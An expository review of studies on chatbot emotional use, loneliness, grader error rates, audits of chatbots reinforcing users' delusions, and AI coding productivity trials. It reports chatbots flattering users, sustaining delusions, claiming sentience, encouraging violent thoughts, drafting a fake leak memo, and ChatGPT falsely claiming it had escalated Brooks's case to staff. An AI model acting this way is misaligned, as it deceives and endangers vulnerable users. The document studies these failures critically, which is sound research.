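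The adjustment for time is a weakness because the mode affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the distant voice and 6.16 with the warm voice. Suppose two people each spent six minutes a day, one typing and one talking to the warm voice. The first used ChatGPT more than was usual for the text group, while the second was typical of the warm-voice group. They may therefore differ in other ways that random assignment would otherwise have balanced. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would avoid this problem, though it would answer a slightly different question. The voice groups' advantages also faded among people who used ChatGPT for longer. With the distant voice, longer use was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than it was with text.

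Losing 61% of the recruits could also have made the groups less comparable, if one condition drove unhappy people away. The final groups averaged 109 people and the smallest had 99, so no condition seems to have lost vastly more people than the others, but the groups could still differ in the kinds of people who stayed.

### Heavy use, voice and self-selection

Heavy users differed from other users in both the logs and the trial. Trial participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less social at the end, even after Fang and colleagues controlled for their starting levels. The top tenth by time spent showed significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence.

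People in both studies chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the studies' agreement doesn't confirm that heavy use does harm. The trial randomised the mode and the task but not the time spent, so the same self-selection could produce the same pattern in both studies. Heavy use also meant different things in the two studies. The trial's heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, which may be little compared with the time spent by those who led ChatGPT's daily rankings. The agreement does support the finding that emotional use is concentrated in a small group, which is worth studying separately.

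The causes may be hard to separate in the trial data. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and socialising tended to fall among people who used it more (−0.217). Yet those who began with the least social contact tended to gain some. Phang and colleagues suspect regression to the mean, in which people who score unusually low on one occasion tend to score closer to average on the next. Even the stronger correlation accounts for under 5% of the variation between people.

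The logs and the trial gave opposite results for voice. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most graders flagged voice conversations between 3 and 10 times as often as typed ones. In the trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, typed conversations contained more emotional signs than spoken ones. Without the trial, readers might have taken the logs as evidence that talking to ChatGPT makes people emotional.

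Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. That is the most natural reading, and it shows how an experiment can correct an impression drawn from records. However, the two voices in the trial were not the ones ordinary users heard. Custom instructions had made one more engaging than usual and the other more distant, and nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. ChatGPT's responses also differed between text and voice. Fang and colleagues' graders found empathetic responses in 47% of its typed messages, 43% of those in the engaging voice and 29% of those in the distant one, so some of the emotion in the typed conversations came from ChatGPT.

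### Correcting a grader's errors

All the log results depend on the graders' accuracy. Moderate accuracy may be enough to compare groups, but small errors can badly distort an estimate of how common a rare problem is.

A grader can miss real cases and can flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. The flagged rate combines real cases with false alarms:

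flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists use for medical screening, where they call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 1.0% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995. The true rate is then (0.010 − 0.005) / (0.800 − 0.005), or about 0.63%. In 100,000 conversations, the grader would catch about 503 of 629 real cases and miss 126. It would also wrongly flag 0.5% of the harmless conversations, which adds 497 false alarms, so about half of its 1,000 flags would be wrong.

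The next table keeps the flagged rate at 1.0% and the sensitivity at 0.80, and changes only the specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.13% | 10% |
| 0.998 | 1.00% | 20% |
| 0.995 | 0.63% | 50% |
| 0.992 | 0.25% | 80% |
| 0.990 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the specificity by less than one percentage point reduces the estimate from above 1% to zero. If the specificity is below 0.990, the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one input must be wrong. Sensitivity matters much less here. At a specificity of 0.995, raising the sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the estimate only from 0.72% to 0.56%.

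Researchers therefore have to measure the specificity very precisely, which requires reading many conversations. If they check 1,000 harmless conversations and find that the grader wrongly flagged five, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 1.2%, and the corrected estimate between zero and 1%. Checking 50,000 would narrow the corrected estimate to between roughly 0.55% and 0.71%. But privacy-preserving analysis is meant to avoid having people read private conversations on that scale. Volunteers who consent could partly solve this problem by supplying the conversations to check, as long as their conversations resemble everyone else's. The trial's participants, for example, had agreed to close analysis of their 31,857 conversations.

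A change in the rate over time is easier to estimate than the rate itself. If the grader's error rates stay constant, subtracting one month's flagged rate from another's largely cancels out the false alarms, and the true change equals the change in the flagged rate divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the figures above, a rise of 0.20 points in the flagged rate would mean a true rise of about 0.25 points. This calculation doesn't hold if the company replaces the grader or rewrites its question between the two months.

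### How many users are in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment in a given week. OpenAI described the figures as initial and said they may change materially as the methods improve. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. OpenAI did not publish its graders' sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected the percentages for grading errors. The last two columns below treat them as uncorrected flagged rates and assume a sensitivity of 0.80, only to show how much the estimates could depend on those errors.

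| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at face value | If specificity is 99.99% | If specificity is 99.95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.4 million | 1.0 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.4 million | 1.0 million |

The estimate for psychosis or mania, the rarest sign, is the most sensitive to small changes. A difference of four harmless users in 10,000 divides it by three. Adding the rows together could count the same person more than once, because one person can show several signs.

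Even a specificity of 99.95% per user may be hard to reach if one flagged message is enough to flag a user, because each message is another chance for a mistake. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000 would falsely flag someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week in about 0.05% of weeks, which is most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of real cases means tolerating some false alarms.

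The graders could also have missed people. People conceal distress, and a later post by OpenAI describes signs of risk that are subtle or spread across many messages. If the graders caught only 40% of people with signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else, the true figure would be about 1.2 million. The number is probably in the hundreds of thousands or more, and the 7 in "0.07%" probably means very little. The estimate is also more than a year old, and ChatGPT's models, safeguards and users have changed since. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be directly comparable.

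OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' replies to people in serious difficulty agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable (a raw figure that includes agreement by chance). The clinicians were judging ChatGPT's answers, not whether the user was psychotic or suicidal. Their agreement on the user's condition might be higher or lower, and neither figure would give the specificity of an AI grader on ordinary traffic.

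The clinicians' judgements are more useful as a check on OpenAI's claims of improvement. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the October model than from GPT-4o. In live traffic, OpenAI estimated reductions of 65% to 80%. Both results favour the October model, but they measure different things, because the live figures compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and the clinicians saw only difficult conversations.

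Ordinary accuracy figures are of little help with rare events. In a newer project, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how ten models treated simulated users. The grader agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed, which is respectable when good and bad behaviour are both common, as they were there. But if only one user in 1,000 showed some sign, a grader that wrongly flagged 5% of the others would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case.

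### AI friendship and loneliness among the young

The logs and the trial did not establish whether emotional use of AI makes people lonely or lonely people seek it out. The same question arises for younger people in a much larger survey, published in November 2026. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the median country, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion or friend, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*. Among daily AI users, 50% had used it for company.

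The researchers found that young people who used AI for company had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness than those who did not, after adjusting for other factors. Odds are the number of people who are very lonely divided by the number who are not, so this does not mean that 70% more of them were very lonely. If 25% of the young people who did not use AI for company were very lonely, about 36% of those who did would be.

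Several explanations could fit that result. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have few others to talk to. Time with a chatbot may replace time with friends. Or something else, such as a move to a new city or a spell of depression, may lead to both. Statistical adjustment can account only for factors that the researchers measured well. They also surveyed each person only once, so the survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that the researchers wrote that their findings cannot determine which explanation is right.

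The sample is another reason for caution. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries. Gallup interviewed nationally representative samples face to face only in Kenya and South Africa. People who answer online surveys may spend more time online than most people and differ from them in their friendships and use of AI, which could make the link look stronger or weaker than it is.

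The ChatGPT trial measured loneliness before people began, so it provides some evidence about whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Participants who started out lonelier went on to have more emotional conversations, which fits the idea that loneliness comes first. Those who spent longer with ChatGPT also ended up lonelier than their starting point would predict, which fits the idea that use comes first, and both could be true. But the participants' average age was about 40, most had never used a companion chatbot, and they chose how long to use ChatGPT.

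To settle the question for young people, researchers would have to randomly assign them to use an AI companion or go without one, and measure their loneliness before and after. Few ethics boards would be happy to let researchers assign companions to lonely teenagers. Paying existing users to take a break would be easier to defend, but stopping may not have the opposite effect of starting.

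## Conversations that reinforce delusions, tested from outside the company

OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania come from conversations that only OpenAI can see. An article from Santa Clara University quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that such disclosures are hard to rely on because AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. To learn what ChatGPT tells people who are losing touch with reality, outsiders have used news reports, lawsuits, transcripts that users shared, and conversations that researchers staged.

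### Lawsuits, news reports and one long transcript

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, October 2025) cited a count of at least 17 people who had reportedly fallen into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. The next month, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations including addiction, delusions and suicide. One lawsuit describes ChatGPT answering 1,460 messages from the same manic user in 48 hours (Wong, *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*). More suits followed in 2026, including one filed in July by Michael Lines, whose logs show ChatGPT persisting after he told it he feared he was delusional (Ars Technica, *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus*, 2026).

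Lawyers quote the passages that help their clients, and journalists choose striking stories, so these records overrepresent the worst conversations. A complete transcript avoids only selective quotation. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) uses the complete transcript of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, the chatbot persuaded Brooks that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. The exchange ran to more than a million words over about 300 hours. Brooks stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini.

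Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it had escalated the conversation and that staff would review it as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not escalate a conversation or trigger a staff review. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him, and its later replies were just as generic.

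Adler also ran AI graders over ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. OpenAI had built these graders for its research with MIT on emotional reliance and released them publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the graders flagged over 85% of the messages for "unwavering agreement" and over 90% for affirming that the user was unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI therefore had the means to detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

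Those percentages would be more informative alongside the rate for ordinary long conversations. If the graders also flag 70% of the messages in a month of harmless chat about gardening, a rate of 85% does little to identify a harmful conversation. Adler ran the graders afterwards, so his result shows what OpenAI could have noticed, but not whether it did.

This single case proves that ChatGPT could sustain a delusion for weeks in somebody with no psychiatric history. It also shows which ideas ChatGPT introduced, how it answered Brooks's doubts, and which safeguards had no effect. It cannot show how often this happens. It is also limited evidence that ChatGPT caused the delusion, because nobody can observe what Brooks would have believed that May without ChatGPT.

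Collecting more transcripts helps only a little with the first of these limits. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. An AI grader applied 28 labels to the 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. But Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of unharmed users, so their percentages describe what happens during delusional spirals and can't be used to estimate how likely a user is to enter one.

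OpenAI answered the Brooks case by saying that he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that newer versions responded better to people in distress. Nobody can check that claim with old transcripts, because each one records a single person talking to the version they had. Comparing versions requires conversations that begin the same way.

### Simulated users, in the app and through the API

One way to get such conversations is to have a second language model play the user, as the AI researcher Sam Paech did in Spiral-Bench, a benchmark he released in the summer of 2025. Its 30 opening messages cover subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness and the user's own grand theories. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, plays a trusting "seeker" for 20 turns, and GPT-5 grades the tested model's replies. Kimi's instructions allow it to follow the tested model into delusional thinking, but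 not to steer the conversation there itself.

Spiral-Bench accesses the models through an API, which programmers use to send text to a model and receive its reply. Ordinary users type into ChatGPT's website or app, where OpenAI can add its own instructions, filters and routing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. Paech co-wrote this paper, which is separate from the one on agent logs.

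The researchers took 14 of the opening messages: five suggesting mania or psychosis, five about conspiracies, and four on other themes. In one message, the user has slept two hours, believes that lifts stop at the floor he thinks of, and wants a "sprint plan" for the day. Each message started four conversations, one with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5 Instant on the ChatGPT website, and one with each model through the API. That made 56 conversations of 20 turns, or 1,120 replies. For the website, research assistants created new paid accounts and copied every message across by hand. They used temporary chats so that ChatGPT would not remember one conversation in the next.

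Two research assistants and an AI grader, GPT-5, scored every reply for eight behaviours. The four positive ones were pushing back, de-escalating, redirecting to safer subjects, and referring the user to help; the negative ones were sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion, and harmful advice. Graders rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and could mark several instances of a behaviour in one reply, so a reply with one strong (3) and one mild (1) piece of flattery would score 4 for sycophancy. The table gives the human graders' average score per turn.

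| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Help referral | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. Its negative score was 1.7 times as high, its positive score was about an eighth as high, and it almost never referred the user to help. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API. Each column has only 14 conversations. If we treat the columns as independent samples, the GPT-4o gap in negative behaviour is about 2.7 times its standard error. The GPT-5 gap is less than half its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The GPT-5 gap in positive behaviour is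 larger, at 1.8 standard errors, but still uncertain.

GPT-5 did better through both the API and the website, but by different amounts. An evaluator with only the API would report that GPT-5 cut negative behaviour by 85%, while the cut was 69% on the website, where people talk to ChatGPT.

Kirgis and colleagues list possible reasons for the gap, including different instructions, safety filters, further training and routing. In early October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*. If the website tests ran after that change, GPT-5 may have written some of the replies counted as GPT-4o's. The scores fit this explanation. On the website, GPT-4o's positive behaviour outweighed its negative behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis,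 which a router might recognise as sensitive, but in none of the five about conspiracies. One grader wrote that GPT-4o in a mania conversation "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5". If routing did affect the replies, the website result would still be accurate for the deployed system, but it would be weaker evidence about GPT-4o's weights.

### When the help came

On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often overall, with scores of 0.81 and 0.85, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's began low and rose until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is better because concern ought to grow as a user becomes more deluded, but an average over the whole conversation hides this difference. The exact shape of each curve is uncertain because each model had 14 conversations.

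Other differences also depended on the length of the test. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated at similar rates in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half. A five-turn test could have missed most of GPT-5's advantage. GPT-4o initially did both less on the website than through the API, but this gap shrank and had closed after turn 15, so whatever was protecting website users seems to have worn off. Twenty turns is also very short compared with Brooks's 300 hours, and the tests used temporary chats, which have no memory of earlier conversations. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that this memory makes delusions worse.

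### The same alias in August and October

Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API using gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that OpenAI can point at a new version of the model. According to OpenAI's documentation, the alias led to the version of GPT-5 then running in ChatGPT. Paech had tested the same alias for Spiral-Bench in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5's launch, so the team could compare his results on the 14 shared openings with their own from early October.

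The AI grader's scores showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in the August version, and roughly the reverse in the October version. The human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found a smaller difference, with 2.6 times as much positive behaviour as negative.

The August figures also seem to conflict with Spiral-Bench's published ranking. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 was one of the two safest models on the benchmark, with more than 86 points, while Deepseek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. The ranking probably referred to another model in the GPT-5 family. OpenAI offered business customers and programmers a GPT-5 separate from the chat version, and a reader in August could easily have assumed the score was ChatGPT's.

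More than the alias may have changed between the two runs. Different people ran them, and the grading procedure may have differed in small ways. Kimi K2 may have played the user differently in October, since the team reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to outside hosts. With one conversation per opening, chance also plays some part. But GPT-4o's API results were about the same in both months. A general change in the simulated user or the grading should have moved those scores too, so most of the reversal probably came from GPT-5 itself.

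There is also an obvious candidate for the cause, the update to GPT-5 Instant that OpenAI released on 3 October. It did far better than the August version in OpenAI's retrospective tests on delusion, psychosis and mania. Those tests were designed to be hard for the August version, but Paech's simulated conversations predated the update. The August version did poorly in both, which makes the result much more credible because the tests are so different. It is still uncertain whether the alias had moved to the new version before the October run.

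If it had, the change was less secret than suggested by the project page for *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which describes model behaviour as changing "silently". OpenAI had announced the update publicly, though the name that API users typed stayed the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* has since recorded at least one such move, on 24 June 2026, when the company pointed the alias chat-latest at a new snapshot.

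A result for an alias needs a test date. GPT-5 showed more positive behaviour than negative in the October API tests, but in August the same alias had shown far more negative behaviour than positive. Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that changes of this kind make safety benchmarking "practically for naught", since GPT-4o's results held steady and GPT-5's moved in the direction OpenAI had announced.

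### How far the graders agreed

The two human graders often disagreed about the same reply. Their scores across all eight behaviours had a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect relationship. The correlation rose to 0.52 when the researchers combined the scores into one positive and one negative total, so part of the disagreement was about which label to use. One grader would mark a passage as escalation or harmful advice, and the other would mark it as delusion reinforcement.

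For the simpler question of whether a behaviour was present at all, Kirgis and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck. Suppose two graders check 100 replies for flattery:

| | B: flattering | B: not flattering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flattering | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| A: not flattering | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 25 = 60 replies. If each had used the same totals but assigned the labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over luck that they achieved:

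kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

Kappa's discount for chance agreement matters most for rare behaviours. If two graders each find harmful advice in 7 out of 100 replies, but both flag only 2 of the same replies, their raw agreement is 90% but their kappa is 0.23.

In the actual study, kappa was 0.73 for help referrals, which are easy to recognise. It was 0.20 for sycophancy, the same as in the table, and 0.13 for harmful advice.

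Low agreement weakens some conclusions much more than others. Each overall figure averages 560 human gradings, so random disagreements largely cancel out and do not account for a difference as large as 7.40 against 2.26. A bias shared by the graders would not cancel out, and their expectations may have widened the gap, because they knew which model they were grading and some wrote about how much better GPT-5 was. But the AI grader, whose instructions did not name the model, found the same overall pattern.

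The evidence that GPT-5 flattered less than GPT-4o is better than the evidence of how much it flattered. Kirgis and colleagues state that GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn on the website, but they base this on a score of 0.78 that weights each instance by strength. Every instance counts for at least 1, so there were at most 0.78 instances per turn, and if the typical instance was moderate, the true number was nearer 0.4. With a kappa of 0.20, a different pair of graders might also use a different threshold for what counts as sycophantic.

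The AI grader's scores correlated more closely with each human's (0.51 and 0.50) than the humans' scores did with each other (0.41). If each human's score combines a shared judgement with independent noise, these figures imply that each human's scores correlate about 0.64 with the shared judgement, and the AI grader's nearly 0.8. The AI grader would then be the least noisy of the three, but not necessarily the best judge, because the shared judgement could itself be mistaken. Its advantage almost disappears when agreement is measured by kappa, which was 0.44 and 0.41 between the AI grader and the two humans, and 0.42 between the humans.

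### What the graders wrote down

The research assistants also wrote free-text notes on each conversation before seeing one another's assessments. Kirgis and colleagues used an AI model to help select which notes to publish, so the published notes are better for discovering problems than for counting them.

Several notes describe sudden changes in a model's behavior. In one mania conversation on the website, GPT-4o calmed the user and recommended professional help for about five turns, then began to escalate rapidly around the seventh. Its average score would be similar to that of a model that was mildly bad throughout, but the two problems need different fixes.

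Other notes show why sycophancy and pushback were hard to score. GPT-5 often opened with a sentence that seemed to endorse the user's conspiracy theory, then corrected a false claim. In one reply it redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. A grader can record both behaviours, but the scores don't show which one a frightened reader would remember. One grader at first thought GPT-5's elaborate language was reinforcing a delusion, but decided on rereading that it was repeating the same content.

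In the strangest case, GPT-5 kept recommending a crisis line until the simulated user, played by Kimi, agreed to call it. The user then reported being in an ambulance and later in hospital, while continuing to type. GPT-5 responded approvingly throughout and never seemed to question the story. Kimi had also strayed from its instructions, which told it to avoid pretending to do things in real life. Because the conversation scored well on help referral, both failures would have counted as a success if no one had read it.

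The transcripts also show harm that a score of 1 to 3 doesn't convey well. In a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o drafted a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, said it looked like "a real internal leak", and offered to write a fake official denial to go with it. A user could send such a document to people who don't know it began as a thought experiment.

### Clinical profiles and replayed transcripts

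*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit based on psychiatric theory. It used 30 simulated users, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. An AI judge scored the chatbots on 13 mental-health risks.

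Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the simulated user and had a more aggressive task than Kimi's. It tried to make the chatbot fail, and it ended the conversation when it judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. The scores therefore measure how chatbots behave under pressure, not how often ordinary users run into problems. The stopping rule also complicates the finding that risk rose as conversations went on, because a conversation that stops at its first clear failure will usually end on its worst turn.

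Concerning behaviour was most severe with simulated psychosis and mania. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o, but Grok was an exception, and Grok 4 had the worst score. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes another audit, by researchers in New York and London, in which Grok also encouraged delusions while a newer ChatGPT model and Claude resisted them. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested simulated users without a psychiatric vulnerability, a control that Kirgis and colleagues lacked, and found less concerning behaviour from the same chatbots.

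Across the three repetitions, scores for the same user and chatbot had an intraclass correlation of 0.75, which means that about a quarter of the variation came from running the conversation again. Kirgis and colleagues ran each conversation only once in their audit, so their results for individual openings are less reliable than their averages.

The phrase "clinically validated" suggests stronger evidence than the paper provides. Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. The AI judge's correlation with an individual clinician was 0.49, and the correlation between two clinicians was 0.41, the same as for the Princeton research assistants. Better-trained graders may therefore not agree more, at least when they judge one exchange at a time. Agreement was much higher (an intraclass correlation of 0.73) when a psychiatrist rated whole conversations, but that psychiatrist was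 the paper's first author and knew what the judge was supposed to measure.

The best-scoring chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came from the same company as the models used as the simulated user and the judge. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore repeated its audit with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's concern score rose from 1.02 to 1.90 on a scale from 1 to 10, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5 had received in the original audit. They consider this enough to rule out favouritism. The result is reassuring, but a fair comparison would repeat the audit for every chatbot, since the other scores might also have changed.

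Both audits rely on a language model to simulate a vulnerable person. *DelusionEval*, by Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), uses real users' conversations instead. It takes 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported harm, stops each at a message from the user, and has a new model write the next reply. The model then receives the next part of the original transcript, regardless of what it wrote. This keeps the user's words authentic, but it cannot show whether a better reply would have changed the course of the conversation.

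Every model tested this way showed fewer delusion-linked behaviours than the original chatbots, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. Moore and colleagues expected some of this improvement because they had selected harmful conversations, and a second attempt at an unusually bad reply will tend to be better. Missing memory, different instructions or another version of GPT-4o could explain the rest. In the October 2025 tests, GPT-4o had looked worse outside ChatGPT than inside it, whereas here it looked better. An evaluator with only API access therefore cannot use a fixed correction for the difference between the API and the product, because the direction of the error can change.

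## Whether AI tools speed up programmers

A model that passes coding benchmarks may not save a programmer time, because the programmer still has to explain the task, wait for the code, check it and repair it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in a randomised trial in early 2025 that AI slowed experienced programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial later that year, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so METR could not reliably compare work done with and without AI.

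### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

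Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time. The developers submitted the finished code for review, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and logged their hours. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or completed pull requests (proposed changes to a project), and AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or splitting one job into two. Defining the tasks before the coin flip largely avoided this problem.

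The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks in the AI group were by chance slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for that.

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts who had read a description of the study predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts who had read it predicted 38%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, the developers' later estimate implies about 96 minutes with AI, while the trial's result implies about 143 minutes.

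The developers reported both their hours and the mistaken estimate of AI's effect. Logging the hours spent on a finished task is fairly easy, and screen recordings provided a check. Estimating AI's effect is harder because it requires comparing the same task done with and without AI, and nobody did the same task twice. The developers were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones (their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6), but they were wrong about whether AI shortened or lengthened those times.

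### What the recordings and interviews explained

To find out why AI had slowed people down, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They discarded recordings that were badly broken, showed cheating or differed from the logged time by more than 20%, which left 84 hours. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen.

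The researchers combined the recordings with interviews, surveys, developers' notes and usage data from Cursor to examine 21 possible causes. They judged five likely, ten unclear and six unlikely. The table lists some from each group.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers already knew the code very well | Larger slowdown on familiar kinds of task; interviews agreed | Likely |
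| AI output was unreliable | Developers accepted under 44% of suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output | Likely |
| AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project | Developers compared it to a new contributor | Likely |
| Developers did more work when they had AI | 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, but less slowdown among those who said their tasks had grown | Unclear |
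| The experiment encouraged overuse of AI | Several developers said so, but the timings showed no clear pattern | Unclear |
| The editor was unfamiliar | Most used a similar editor in both conditions, and they were still 24% slower with AI | Unlikely |
| Developers used AI when it was forbidden | Three cases in 54 recordings | Unlikely |

Developers' excessive optimism about AI was another likely cause of the slowdown. They could always choose not to use AI, so if they had judged its effect correctly, having access to it should not have slowed them down. One developer described wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and starting again by hand.

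These explanations are less certain than the slowdown itself. The trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably, and the researchers sometimes asked leading questions to test their hypotheses. The interviewees had also misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, so their accounts of what slowed them down may also be unreliable. The recordings and the Cursor data do not rely on self-reports.

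Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to beginners, new projects or later models. It is now mainly a historical result about early-2025 tools, but it still shows how badly experienced users can misjudge whether a tool saves them time.

### Why the follow-up broke down

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. The two groups recorded more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. METR (2026) announced the figures in February and called them very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown.

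The main problem was that programmers had become less willing to work without AI. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run programs by themselves, spread quickly during 2025. More developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI. METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut, but both changed at once.

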